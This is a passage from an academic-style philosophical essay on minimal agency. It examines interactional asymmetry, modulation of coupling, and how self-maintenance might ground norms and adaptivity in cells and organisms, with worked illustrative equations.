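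A system can score high on determining its own future without acting. A light that blinks on a timer, for example, scores one bit regardless of its surroundings. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) compares how strongly a pattern and its surroundings each influence the pattern's next state in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules. The pattern counts as determining itself if its own influence is greater. The paper treats this as necessary but not sufficient for agency.

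Barandiaran and colleagues had two objections to the statistical account. The measures tend to rest on assumptions that many interactions violate, such as that the statistical properties of the data stay the same over time. They can also miss clear cases of action. Someone who dives off a cliff follows almost the same path through the air as someone who falls off it. From 20 metres, the fall lasts about two seconds, and the push that distinguishes the dive adds only a fraction of a second. Gravity, air resistance and wind account for nearly all of the recorded motion in both cases.

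This counterexample is weaker than it looks. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls might reveal the difference, so the problem is partly a shortage of data. The counterexample also does little to undermine measures based on intervention. If someone had stopped the diver's legs from straightening, the diver would still be on the cliff, whereas a person blown off by a gust would have fallen anyway. The example does show that correlations recorded during an interaction are an unreliable guide to who started it.

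Another limitation Albantakis notes is that measures calculated from observed behaviour depend on the environment where it took place, so they are not properties of the agent alone. This is less of a problem for measuring asymmetry, which concerns a particular interaction. A person can be active in one interaction and passive in another at the same time, like a passenger reading on a train.

### Changing the terms

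The bird, the diver and the cell with its pumps all change the conditions under which they interact with their surroundings. When a bird tilts a wing, the same wind carries it somewhere else. Barandiaran and colleagues base their own account on such modulation, because the idea claims less than causation does and is less problematic. They express it in three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

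Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The symbols have the following meanings.

- S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment.
- Q is the whole set of conditions and constraints on the coupling, including constraints inside each of the two systems.
- F and G are the rules that give the rates of change of S and E. The subscript Q indicates that the rules depend on those conditions.
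- p is the part of Q that the agent can alter, and Δp is the change in it.
- H is the rule by which the agent's state produces that change, and T is the interval during which the rule applies.

In the first two equations, each side's rate of change depends on the states of both. The asymmetry is in the third equation, where p changes with the state of the agent, and no matching equation makes it change with the state of the environment.

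Before the jump, the diver is standing on rock. Q includes gravity, the height of the cliff, the position of the edge and p, the contact between the diver's feet and the rock. As the leg muscles contract, S changes and the feet leave the rock, which ends the contact. Gravity is unchanged, but nothing now holds the diver up, so the first two equations describe a falling body instead of a standing one. The muscles start the fall by removing the condition that was preventing it, and they supply almost none of its energy.

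The third equation holds only for an interval because the diver can end contact with the rock only while that contact exists. Once in the air, the diver cannot regain it by moving the legs. The diver can still tuck or stretch, which changes the air resistance and the angle of entry into the water, but these movements modulate different conditions, each over its own interval. Agents need not modulate their interactions all the time. In the extreme case, Barandiaran and colleagues accept a system that can only stop an interaction.

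The effect also depends on the parts of Q that the agent cannot control. A few metres back from the edge, the same muscle contraction produces only a hop. The environment can also change p by accident, as when a ledge crumbles under someone's feet. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore say only that the environment "typically" does not modulate the coupling, while an agent modulates it systematically and repeatedly.

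The word "typically" is a problem when the environment contains other agents. When two people carry a table downstairs, each constantly changes the conditions the other is working under, so each has an environment that modulates the coupling as systematically as they do. Such cases are common. According to Popova and Rączaszek-Leonardi's *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology* (2020), enactivism, an approach to the mind that shares this account of agency, treats regulating one's relation to the environment as often a joint activity. It would be odd if having a partner made someone less of an agent. The full definition by Barandiaran and colleagues avoids this result because it requires only that the change in the coupling depend on the system, without comparing the system to its environment. That version seems better, although it makes "asymmetry" a slightly misleading name, since two agents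 can each satisfy the condition in relation to the other.

Many events that are not actions also satisfy interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran contrasts jumping with being pushed by the wind, and the third equation distinguishes them. But it does not distinguish the diver from someone who trips and stumbles over the edge, because the stumbler's own leg movements also ended the contact with the rock. Only the diver's movements are coordinated towards an outcome. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that asymmetry does not fully capture this difference and rely on the normativity condition to account for it.

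Some machines also meet the asymmetry condition. James Watt's governor has two weights that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and partly close the valve that admits the steam. If the engine and its governor are the system and the boiler is its environment, the system changes how it is coupled to the boiler whenever its speed changes. If the engine is not an agent, it must fail one of the other two conditions.

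Barandiaran and colleagues also require that the agent as a whole produce the modulation. If a component inside the agent follows a fixed rule and ignores everything else happening there, they regard it as an external constraint located inside the agent, because the component would be the source of the action. The equations do not capture this requirement, since H_T(S) might depend on only one small part of S. The requirement is also hard to apply to reflexes. When something touches the eye, a short chain of nerve cells closes the eyelid with little involvement from the rest of the animal, yet the blink protects the animal. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of such behaviour open.

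### A cell that opens its pores

A small calculation shows how modulation differs from an ordinary change in an interaction. It is an illustration and not a model of any real cell. Let S be the concentration of sugar inside a cell and E the concentration in the pond around it. The pond is so large that the cell does not noticeably affect it, so E stays at 10. Sugar enters through pores at a rate proportional to the difference between E and S, and the cell uses it up at a rate proportional to S:

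dS/dt = Q(E − S) − d·S

Here Q measures how open the pores are, and d, which is 1, measures how quickly the cell uses sugar. The concentration stops changing when sugar enters as fast as the cell uses it, which happens at

S = QE / (Q + d)

If Q is 0.5, the sugar concentration S settles at 5/1.5, or 3.33. The cell then opens more pores, raising Q to 1. At first S is still 3.33, so the cell uses sugar at the same rate as before, but the inflow has doubled from 3.33 to 6.67. The concentration therefore rises until the two rates match again, at 10/2, or 5. In the notation of the three equations, p is the openness of the pores, Δp is 0.5, and T is the short time they take to open.

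The sugar still flows from where there is more of it to where there is less. The cell uses no energy to move it, though it may use a little to open the pores. The energy account would miss this case for the same reason it misses the gliding bird.

The concentration inside could also have risen to 5 without the cell doing anything differently. If Q stays at 0.5 and the pond's concentration rises to 15, the formula gives 7.5/1.5 = 5. Someone who measured only the sugar inside could not tell whether the pond had become richer or the cell had taken more from the same pond. Barandiaran gives a very similar example as a minimal candidate for acting, in which a membrane modulates how much food enters a protocell and how much waste leaves. Passive osmosis does not qualify, because the cell does nothing to change how its membrane lets water through.

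### Parameter or variable

The argument so far depends on treating Q as a parameter. But a modeller could just as well treat it as a variable. Suppose that the pores respond gradually to the sugar inside the cell:

dQ/dt = 5 − S

The pores open further while S is below 5 and narrow while it is above. Starting from S = 3.33 and Q = 0.5, the concentration and the pores overshoot slightly and then settle at S = 5 and Q = 1, the same values as before. This time, S and Q are two variables that affect each other, with no separate act of modulation. If we count both as parts of the cell's state, the cell and the pond are again just two coupled systems, and there is no longer a third equation.

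A modeller can attribute a modulation to the pond as easily as deny one to the cell. In the first version of the example, E was a fixed number in the cell's equation, and therefore a parameter. A downpour that dilutes the pond changes this parameter, so the modeller could say that the environment has modulated the cell.

Barandiaran and colleagues concede that whether something counts as modulation or as coupling between variables is often "a matter of choice for the modeler". This concession is serious because their account of individuality was supposed to stop agency from depending on where an observer draws a boundary. If asymmetry depends on how an observer writes the equations, the same problem returns.

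Their first reply, given alongside the equations, is that some of the constraints in p may be non-holonomic. A modeller can write a holonomic constraint as an equation between positions. For instance, a bead on a circular wire of radius R always satisfies x² + y² = R², so a single angle gives its position and the constraint needs no separate treatment. A non-holonomic constraint cannot be eliminated in this way. The ground under the diver is an example, because it stops the feet from sinking but not from rising, and so constrains the diver only during contact.

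This reply shows that some constraints are more than a convenience of notation, but we cannot tell from the type of constraint which side changed it. A boulder rolling off the cliff loses contact with the same ground, yet it does not act. Engineers also routinely simulate such events by switching between one set of equations for a foot on the ground and another for a foot in the air.

The later paper *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) suggests a better version of the reply. It treats agency as modulating the parameters and constraints of a coupling, and allows this modulation to change the sets of variables and parameters. The rewriting objection depends on having a complete list of variables at the start, but a modeller of the protocell might reasonably have left lactose out until the cell gained the enzyme that made lactose food. Still, a modeller with hindsight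 can include every variable from the beginning and set the unused ones to zero. So the objection still holds in principle, though it has less force for anyone trying to predict what a living thing will do next.

In the conclusion of their 2009 paper, Barandiaran and colleagues also suggest, without developing the idea, that the mechanisms that generate an agent's behaviour may be more complex than the coupling they modulate. This fits a bacterium, whose internal chemistry is far more elaborate than the flow of sugar across its membrane. It would also direct attention inside the system, which is probably the right place to look. Albantakis points out that two agents with the same input-output behaviour must share the same amount of information between their sensors and motors, even if their internal networks are very different. Measuring that information therefore cannot detect the difference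 that Barandiaran and colleagues have in mind.

But complexity is a poor measure of activity. An animal under anaesthetic keeps most of its complexity while someone else controls nearly everything that happens to it. The cell with the pores, by contrast, can change its sugar intake with only a very simple mechanism. Nobody has specified which measure of complexity to use or how large the difference has to be.

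A more promising answer combines individuality with experiments. An experimenter could hold the sugar inside the illustrative cell constant and vary the sugar outside, then do the reverse. The pores would respond only in the second experiment, because the equation for dQ/dt contains S but not E. This result doesn't depend on whether we call Q a parameter or a variable, or on the modeller choosing to count the pores as part of the cell, provided that they are part of its self-maintaining network. Barandiaran gives another reason to attend to what controls such constraints. Knowing the size of a sieve's holes is more useful for explaining why only the fine particles of flour have passed through than following every particle.

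This test identifies where a change in the coupling comes from, but many real channels respond directly to something outside the cell, such as the chemical signals that open channels in nerve cells, so the change may have sources both inside and outside. The environment can also act indirectly. If the pond becomes poorer, the sugar inside the cell falls, and this opens the pores. The condition allows for such chains because it requires only that the change depend on the agent's own state. Some researchers require more. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), for example, think that interactions at a single level cannot explain how an act begins (*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*). The test can also locate the source of a modulation without establishing that the modulation is an action. An experiment on Watt's governor, for instance, would show that its valve responds to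 the speed of the engine.

In the chapter *Sensorimotor agency* of their book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran propose that a sensorimotor agent is made an individual by the acts it performs. A sensorimotor scheme is an organized pattern of sensing and moving, such as reaching for a cup, and the agent is a network of schemes that stabilize one another. If this is right, the adjustments that modulate the interaction are among the processes that make up the agent, not the work of an agent that exists apart from them. That gives a less arbitrary reason to attribute them to the agent rather than the environment. However, an observer still has to determine which patterns of movement stabilize one another, and many of those patterns involve objects in the environment as much as the body.

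Barandiaran and colleagues thought further progress would most probably come from linking asymmetry to norms. The downpour and the opening of the pores both alter how much sugar the cell receives, but only the cell can starve. A change in the pores can therefore succeed or fail for the cell, while nothing in the exchange is a success or failure for the pond. Rewriting Q as a variable doesn't change this. This reply comes closest to answering the objection because it explains why we should care which side altered the coupling.

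Its drawback is that asymmetry is no longer independent of normativity. In their survey of cases, Barandiaran and colleagues count the patient as the active source of a tremor and say that only the norm is missing. If being a source requires a norm, the patient is not the source either. Their full definition already suggests this dependence, since it requires the modulation to help maintain the system and derives the asymmetry from that requirement. The norms must then belong to the system itself, because an observer who supplied them would also be deciding which side acts.

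## How self-maintenance could give rise to norms

If a bacterium swims in a pond with more sugar at one end and never gets any nearer to the sugar, a biologist might say that it has failed to climb the gradient. But nobody would say that a planet had failed to follow its orbit. If Mars were not where astronomers had predicted, the mistake would be theirs. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, use this contrast to introduce the problem of normativity. The laws of physics apply to both the bacterium and the planet, and they include no standard of success or failure. If the bacterium can fail, it must be subject to some further standard, or norm, whose origin has to be explained.

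A machine's norms come from the people who design and use it. A coffee machine that makes no coffee is broken because its designers and owners want it to make coffee, but a sculptor looking for a steel box would find nothing wrong with it. Barandiaran and Egbert call such norms derived. An intrinsic norm depends instead on the organization of the system to which it applies. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's norms to be intrinsic, so they have to explain how a network of chemical reactions could have norms that nobody gave it.

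### The argument from precarious existence

Their explanation starts from the fact that some systems last only by continuing to work. The argument has six steps:

1. Some systems exist only as long as their own activity maintains the conditions they need.
2. This activity can fall short of what those conditions require.
3. If it falls far enough short, the system ceases to exist.
4. So there is a difference between what the system does and what it has to do to continue.
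5. The system's own existence depends on that difference, whether or not anyone is watching.
6. So some outcomes are good or bad for the system itself.

A planet has no norms on this account, because it doesn't have to do anything to go on existing. Hans Jonas similarly thought that inertia is enough to preserve a lifeless object, but that an organism persists through "something which has to be done in order to stay on at all" (quoted by Barandiaran and Egbert). Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) put the point in terms of closure in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. They argue that a self-maintaining system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist, so the conditions of its existence are the norms of its activity.

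The first three steps are matters of chemistry and hard to dispute. The fourth is also true, but "has to" only states what an outcome requires, not that the outcome is good. A firework has to get hot enough before it can explode, but that doesn't make exploding good for the firework. The fifth step is meant to supply the missing reason to call an outcome good, which is that a living cell's activity keeps the cell itself in existence. Most critics can accept this description of the cell but deny that it makes anything good or bad.

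The argument also applies to some nonliving things. A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporizes the wax and draws in fresh oxygen, so by the same six steps a draught is bad for the flame. Mossio and colleagues accept that flames have this circular organization and hold that such organization is enough to ground norms. The running of a pendulum clock also qualifies, since the pendulum and the escape wheel keep each other moving. Requiring closure of constraints, under which a system has to produce several of the structures that steer its own processes, would exclude both. Anyone who finds it absurd that a flame could have welfare should probably add this requirement. The alternative is to accept that norms of this minimal kind are common, and to distinguish agents by their ability to act on them.

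### Establishing norms and following them

The French physician and philosopher Georges Canguilhem rejected the idea that illness is a departure from the statistical average. A trained runner may have a resting pulse of 45, far below average, and be perfectly healthy. The norm has to take account of how the individual body works. Canguilhem concluded that life itself is "a normative activity", and that in the fullest sense the normative is whatever establishes norms.

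Barandiaran and Egbert adopt his distinction between establishing a norm and following one. An organism establishes a norm because its organization determines what it needs, and it follows the norm if its behaviour tends to meet those needs. An organism can establish a norm without following it. Strong radiation kills people, so the human body establishes a norm of avoiding it. But we cannot sense radiation, as *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) notes, so without instruments we do not follow that norm.

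This helps to explain why a Parkinson's tremor is not an action. Having good or bad effects is not enough, because an action has to belong to behaviour that follows a norm. The tremor may well be bad for the patient, since it makes eating and dressing harder, but the patient's body does not adjust it in response to these effects.

Barandiaran and Egbert call norms "virtual" because nothing in a cell's present state specifies them. Norms consist in what would happen to the cell under various conditions, and in how those conditions would have to change for it to survive. Barandiaran and Egbert measure this required change with what they call the normative field. The norm does not itself move the cell, so some mechanism has to make the cell's behaviour fit it.

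### What the parts of an organism are for

Christensen and Bickhard (2002) use the same reasoning to explain biological function in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*. They treat an organism as a web of interdependent processes. In their simplest case there are three processes, A, B and C. A can operate only while B and C each stay within a certain range, and similar limits apply to B and C. All three also need suitable conditions outside the system. These limits are the norms. The organization survives while it stays within them and otherwise breaks down.

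Failures can therefore be more or less serious. When a heart stops, nutrients no longer reach the cells, and every other process in the body depends on the cells. A monkey's shortsightedness directly affects only how it guides its movements, and the monkey may compensate by relying on its hearing or its companions. On this account, parts can also contribute to tasks they are not specialized for. The calf muscles, for example, help move blood through the legs, which is one reason passengers who sit still on a long flight can develop clots.

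Mossio and colleagues give an explicit definition. A part of a system has a function if

- it contributes to maintaining the system's organization,
- that organization helps to produce and maintain the part, and
- the system produces several different structures that contribute in different ways.

| Case | Helps to maintain the system? | Does the system produce it? | Does the system have differentiated parts? | Verdict |
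|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beating heart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a function |
| Oxygen in the air | Yes | No | Yes | Useful, but has no function |
| The hot gas of a candle flame | Yes | Yes | No | Has no function |
| A heart that has stopped | No | Yes | Yes | Dysfunctional |

The last row is a problem because if a part has a function only when it contributes to the organism, a stopped heart has no function, and it is unclear what it is failing to do. Mossio and colleagues answer that functions belong to types of part within a class of systems. The class may allow several "regimes of self-maintenance", or ways of staying alive. People who go blind shift to a regime that does not depend on sight, but every regime available to humans requires circulating blood. This explains how a stopped heart can malfunction, but it judges the individual by a class to which someone has assigned it, whereas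 Canguilhem wanted the individual to set the standard.

Christensen and Bickhard avoid the problem by defining dysfunction as an unmet requirement. When the heart stops, the cells do not get the nutrients they need, which is a fact about this body. Their account does not identify which part is at fault, and they allow that evolutionary history may help to settle that. Agency does not seem to require identifying the faulty part, because it depends on whether things go well or badly for the whole system.

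### Present organization or past selection

Most philosophers of biology have looked for norms in evolution instead. On Ruth Millikan's account, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to favour them. The heart's function is to pump blood because animals whose hearts pumped blood left more descendants. The account easily explains malfunction, because a heart that stops is failing to do what selection favoured hearts for doing.

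The two accounts usually agree, since parts that help keep an organism going tend to be parts that selection has favoured. They disagree about new traits. Suppose a mutation gives a bacterium an enzyme for digesting lactose just as its usual food runs out. The enzyme keeps the bacterium alive, and the bacterium keeps making the enzyme, so on the organizational account the enzyme has a function at once. On the evolutionary account, it has no function yet because selection has not had a chance to favour it, though its copies in later generations will have one even if they work in exactly the same way.

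In a more extreme hypothetical case, chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule double of a bacterium, so the double has no history. It would swim towards sugar and starve without it, just like the original. Christensen and Bickhard report that Millikan accepted in 1989 that such a double has no functions. On the organizational account, it has all the functions of the original.

The accounts can also disagree about traits that have stopped being useful. For example, if a fish's ancestors moved into a dark cave, its eyes may no longer help it. On the organizational account, such eyes have lost their function, but on the standard evolutionary account they still have one. Some evolutionary theorists avoid this result by counting only recent selection.

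Christensen and Bickhard have two main complaints about the evolutionary account. One is that having a function in Millikan's sense makes no difference to what happens, since the bacterium and its double behave identically. This complaint may also apply to the organizational account, because Barandiaran and Egbert say that organizational norms have no causal effect either. The organizational account still has the advantage that its norms depend on facts about the present system, and whether the system meets them determines whether it survives.

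Their other complaint is that selection presupposes norms, because it favours useful traits, and to be useful is already to be good for something. A defender of Millikan can fairly reply that "useful" here only means that a trait increases the number of descendants, which is an ordinary causal fact. But the organizational theorist must answer a similar objection, that "good for the cell" may only mean that something helps the cell to last.

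The organizational account seems preferable as a definition of agency because it doesn't depend on ancestry. If two bacteria were identical, it would be strange to call only one of them an agent because the other had no ancestors. It would be just as strange to rule out a protocell because chemists had built it from scratch.

### From what is to what ought to be

David Hume observed that no number of statements about what is the case seems to justify a conclusion about what ought to be. The argument from precarious existence appears to make this mistake, because it starts with facts about chemistry and ends with conclusions about what is good and bad.

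Barandiaran and Egbert answer with an idea from Kant, who looked for norms in the conditions that make something possible. For example, if everybody always lied, nobody could communicate through language, so truthfulness is a condition of linguistic communication and therefore a norm for it. This norm does not come from observing how often people tell the truth. In the same way, an organism's norms come from what makes its existence possible, not from what it happens to do.

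This account explains how behaviour can depart from a norm, but the norm remains conditional. Truthfulness matters if communication is to continue, and finding sugar matters if the bacterium is to survive. One can still ask why communication should continue or the bacterium should survive. The philosopher David Enoch made a similar objection in 2006 to attempts to derive the norms of human conduct from the nature of action. He argued that even if a creature has to respect certain norms to count as an agent, it may have no reason to be an agent.

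Part of the difficulty goes away if we separate what is good for something from what anyone ought to do. An antibiotic is bad for the bacteria that cause cholera, but a doctor still has good reason to prescribe it. The argument from precarious existence needs to show only that the drug is bad for the bacteria, not that the doctor, or even the bacteria themselves, have a reason to keep them alive.

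A sceptic may object that "bad for the bacteria" just means "likely to end them", with no norm involved. Christensen and Bickhard reply that the difference between function and dysfunction reflects a physical difference. A living system exists only while it stays far from equilibrium, and once it no longer exists, nothing can be good or bad for it. Every other outcome that might matter to an organism therefore depends on its survival, though this does not prove that survival is itself good. The argument supports a standard that nobody chose and that the organism can fail to meet, but it does not give that standard any authority.

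Bickhard (2004) challenges Hume's argument that "ought" cannot be derived from "is". Hume's conclusion follows if any new term, such as "ought", must abbreviate terms already in the premises, since replacing the abbreviation would leave only statements about what is. But some terms are defined implicitly. The axioms of geometry, for example, define "point" and "line" by how points and lines relate to each other, without supplying a phrase that could replace either word. If norms are also defined implicitly, Hume's argument does not show that they could never emerge from facts. This would not establish that they emerge from self-maintenance in particular.

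### Whether a solitary cell can get anything wrong

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one* (2013), object that the tradition has confused norms with dispositions. Sugar, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry. They contrast this with Manolo, a heavy smoker who is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. He stops after his doctor warns him that he is likely to develop a chronic lung disease. He still has the urge, but a norm now keeps him from acting on it. Nothing comparable happens to a bacterium, which has dispositions but nobody to correct them.

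The deeper argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A teacher trains a pupil to add 2, using numbers below 1000. Asked for 1000 + 2, the pupil answers 1004. He says he is going on as before, because he took the rule to be to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and still more after that. Every example he has seen fits this interpretation. If following a rule only meant acting in a way that fits some interpretation of it, no answer could be wrong. Wittgenstein concluded that nobody can follow a rule privately, because thinking one was following it would then be the same as following it.

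Heras-Escribano and colleagues argue that norms need a community. To follow a norm, an agent must be able to make mistakes and to distinguish following the norm from merely seeming to, and it learns that distinction when others correct it. They accept that a cell's behaviour is directed at goals and can succeed or fail, but they deny that a cell which fails to survive has done anything incorrect.

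Some of this disagreement is about the word "norm". If a norm is a rule that one can understand and misapply, bacteria have none. But Barandiaran and colleagues, who used "norm" and "goal" interchangeably, needed only a standard of success that does not come from an observer. Heras-Escribano and colleagues largely grant that cells can succeed or fail.

Wittgenstein's argument also has less force here than against a private rule, because it applies where the follower's own opinion settles what is correct. Whether a bacterium acts correctly does not depend on any opinion it might have. If it is disposed to swim towards a chemical that it cannot digest, it does exactly what it is disposed to do and starves. Its disposition can therefore differ from what would succeed, even without a community to judge it.

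A more practical objection concerns how to distinguish a failure of the cell from the effect of a hostile environment. We can do this by comparing what the cell did with what it could have done. If the cell swims in circles when there is sugar at the other end of the pond, its behaviour contributed to its death, whereas no way of swimming would have saved it in a pond without sugar. The comparison requires us to decide which movements were possible for the cell, which is hard to establish for most organisms.

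In *Enactivism, action and normativity* (2015), the same three philosophers also reject the idea that statements about norms describe facts. They think these statements evaluate actions and help us make sense of them. Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García (2018), in *Naturalism, non-factualism, and normative situated behaviour*, extend this view to unreflective behaviour. If they are right, no discovery about metabolism could make it true that a bacterium had done badly. That would undermine the evolutionary account as much as the organizational one. It would also make medicine hard to understand, because "this kidney is failing" looks like a claim that a blood test can confirm.

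Heras-Escribano and colleagues also charge the tradition with circularity, because it defines individuals by their actions and actions by the norms of individuals. Christensen and Bickhard had already answered a similar charge. On their account, an autonomous system holds together as a unit and does the work that holds it together. A rock holds together without doing work, and many processes do work that does not hold them together. So we can identify the two features separately and then look for systems that combine them, without mentioning norms.

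### Behaviour that does not keep the agent alive

Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn, stop eating on the way, and die soon afterwards. If an organism's norms come only from what keeps it alive, then this migration, the salmon's most strenuous behaviour, either is governed by none of the salmon's own norms or violates one.

Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive organs have no function in maintaining the individual. They suggest that the organs have a function in a larger system, made up of organisms that successively produce one another. Individuals maintain this system, and it produces new individuals. In 2009 they admitted that nobody had worked out a theory of such systems. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) argued that parent and offspring can count as parts of a single self-maintaining organization that extends through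 time. Christensen and Bickhard go further and treat a whole species as an autonomous system held together by reproduction.

This explains what reproductive organs are for, but it is less helpful in explaining agency, because the norm belongs to the lineage and the individual salmon acts on it. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted an agent to act on norms that arise from the agent itself. A worker bee that dies after stinging an intruder raises the same problem, since the colony benefits. Treating the colony as the real agent would avoid the problem, but the stinging bee would then be no more an agent than a white blood cell attacking an infection. It seems better to accept that one system can act on norms that another establishes, and to drop the requirement that all of an agent's norms come from its own survival.

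Human beings provide harder cases. Someone on a hunger strike refuses food for a political cause, and this need not benefit any lineage. The body's norms still apply, because going without food is bad for the striker, and the protest depends on this for its force. But the strike shows that people can act on other norms, which can override those of the body.

Barandiaran and colleagues allowed for norms that begin in society, provided that the individual internalizes them. Mojica argues in *The enactive naturalization of normativity* that this needs more explanation. If an individual's basic make-up motivates it to maintain itself, it is unclear how norms unrelated to its maintenance could come to motivate it. Other writers in the tradition try to explain this by identifying other things that maintain themselves, such as a person's social identity or a network of habits. A hunger striker,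 for example, might be preserving an identity as a committed protester while harming their body. Mojica objects that people also pick up habits that make no difference to who they are. She proposes separating an agent's own point of view from the criteria by which others judge its behaviour, and basing the account on how meaning works in practice.

Extending self-maintenance to identities could make the theory unfalsifiable, because any apparent exception could be explained as preserving some identity. To avoid this, its defenders would have to show, with evidence other than the behaviour they want to explain, that the identity would fade without that behaviour.

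### Three models of norm-following

Even if self-maintenance establishes norms, an organism still has to follow them. *The Challenge of Normativity*, published in *Adaptive Behavior*, requires that the organism's behaviour respond now to differences between better and worse conditions. It is not enough for the behaviour to turn out well by accident or because selection favoured it in the past. The paper compares three simple models by this standard.

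Barandiaran and Egbert's autopoietic model simulates a cell with a metabolism that determines how much food it needs, and a separate mechanism that moves it towards food. The metabolism establishes norms and the movement happens to satisfy them, but the metabolism has no influence on the mechanism. They describe such a system as following its norms "blindly", and suggest making the cell's movement depend on the state of its metabolism.

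The thermodynamic model is a laboratory experiment in which researchers put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and apply a high voltage, 26,000 volts in one version. Within a minute the beads link up into branching trees that carry current to the edge of the dish. The trees repair themselves, bend around obstacles, and look like foraging animals as they sweep back and forth collecting electric charge from the surface of the oil. Their behaviour tends towards states that produce entropy faster, which roughly means that they use up the available electrical energy more quickly. Preserving the tree may be only a side effect of this tendency under conditions that the experimenters arranged. It is also doubtful whether the tree separates itself from the rest of the apparatus enough to have norms of its own.

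Terrence Deacon's autogen is a hypothetical molecular system in which two processes support each other. Molecules speed up one another's formation, and a by-product of these reactions assembles into a shell like that of a virus. The shell keeps the molecules together, and if it breaks, the reactions can resume and rebuild it. An autogen is therefore more plausibly an individual than the bead tree, and it directs chemical tendencies towards its own preservation. But it does little except hold itself together. It cannot move towards better conditions as the trees do, and the explanation of why it has the right structure still relies on selection.

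*The Challenge of Normativity* combines the strengths of the three. It concludes that a system follows norms in a minimal sense if it meets two conditions. First, its self-maintaining processes must include a tendency to follow some gradient that roughly tracks what is good for it. Second, variables belonging to those processes must direct that tendency. The gradient serves as a proxy, so a cell can detect sugar, which usually goes with survival, instead of detecting its chances of survival. The paper leaves open whether norms of survival are the only basic kind.

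This relaxation is sensible, since no organism could sense everything that affects its survival. It also makes mistakes possible, because a proxy can mislead. A bacterium that follows a harmless but useless chemical is relying on a proxy in circumstances where it doesn't work. The paper accepts that proxies work only in a limited range of circumstances, but it doesn't say how wide that range must be. It also doesn't define precisely how responsive the behaviour must be, although it finds the autogen inadequate mainly because its behaviour isn't responsive enough.

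## Self-regulation: detecting and correcting a drift towards breakdown

A cell that looks for food only once it has started to fall apart is usually too late. To follow the norm of staying alive, it has to respond to how well or badly it is doing while it can still recover. But the original theory of self-production, or autopoiesis, doesn't distinguish between living cells that are doing well and those that are doing badly. Di Paolo (2005) pointed out in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a network of reactions either regenerates itself and its boundary or does not. A cell that will die within an hour but still regenerates itself is as autopoietic as a well-fed one.

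The theory allows a cell to be robust, meaning it can absorb some disturbances and carry on, but robustness need not involve any response to danger. The only failure the theory recognizes is destruction. This leaves out conditions such as hunger, fatigue and illness, which come in degrees and usually change what an organism does. Di Paolo concluded that self-production had to be supplemented with a capacity he called adaptivity.

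### From Ashby's limits to adaptivity

The idea has a precedent in the work of W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby proposed that an animal's behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables within physiological limits. These are quantities closely tied to survival, such as body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake (Di Paolo, 2006, lecture slides). Ashby rejected the suggestion that behaviour is adaptive if the animal responds correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" could only mean whatever the experimenter thought the animal ought to do.

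If each essential variable is an axis on a graph, the limits enclose a viable region and the animal's condition is a point moving inside it. An organism's own chemistry can set these limits. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell whose reactions speed up so much above 57°C that waste builds up faster than it can leave, and the cell bursts. A cell with different reactions would have a different limit.

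Ashby's definition has two shortcomings as an account of agency. It treats a state just inside the limits as no worse than one in the middle. It also makes adaptation a kind of stability, and stability is very common. Ashby observed that any stable system returns to its resting state after a disturbance, so one can describe even a pendulum as seeking a goal.

Di Paolo kept the viable region and added the direction in which the system is moving. His definition of adaptivity has five parts.

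- Adaptivity is a capacity of a system to regulate "its states and its relation to the environment". A cell regulates its states when it makes more of an enzyme, and its relation to the environment when it swims away from acid.
- The system has this capacity "in some circumstances", so it need not cope with everything. Sweating cools a person on a hot day but not in a fire.
- The capacity matters when the system's states are "sufficiently close to the boundary of viability".
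- Near the boundary, "tendencies are distinguished and acted upon" according to whether they lead towards the boundary or away from it. Two people may have equally low blood sugar, but if one has just eaten and the other is still running, only the runner's sugar is falling.
- The response weakens or reverses the dangerous tendency, so that the system does not reach the boundary "with an outward velocity".

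Let d be the system's distance from the boundary. When d is small and shrinking (dd/dt < 0), an adaptive system increases dd/dt early enough that d is no longer shrinking if it reaches zero.

A system distinguishes tendencies in this sense if some mechanism in it works differently when sugar is falling than when it is rising, which doesn't require awareness. A pendulum isn't adaptive, because it still exists when it stops swinging. A candle flame has to keep burning to exist, but it isn't adaptive either, because it has no mechanism that responds when it begins to go out.

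Barandiaran and Egbert thought this the most complete definition available, but they could not use it to measure anything because it does not specify how close is "sufficiently close", how to measure a tendency, or whether there is more than one kind of boundary. They also found that most existing models treated the limits and the behaviour separately. Some modellers, including Beer, took the limits as given and studied how an animal stays within them, while others modelled a metabolism that had limits but no behaviour. In Barandiaran and Egbert's own earlier models, the limits came from the simulated cell, but only as crude physical events such as the bursting of its membrane. Real organisms usually lose the ability to maintain themselves some time before they disintegrate.

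### A metabolism in one equation

To locate that earlier point, Barandiaran and Egbert simplified a metabolism as far as they could. A is the concentration of all the molecules that make up the metabolism, and F is the concentration of food. There are two processes:

2A + F ⇌ 3A

A → waste

In the first process, two units of A turn a unit of food into a third unit of A, and the reaction can also run backwards. In the second, A decays by itself. Together they give

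dA/dt = −k_b·A³/6 + k_f·F·A²/2 − k_d·A

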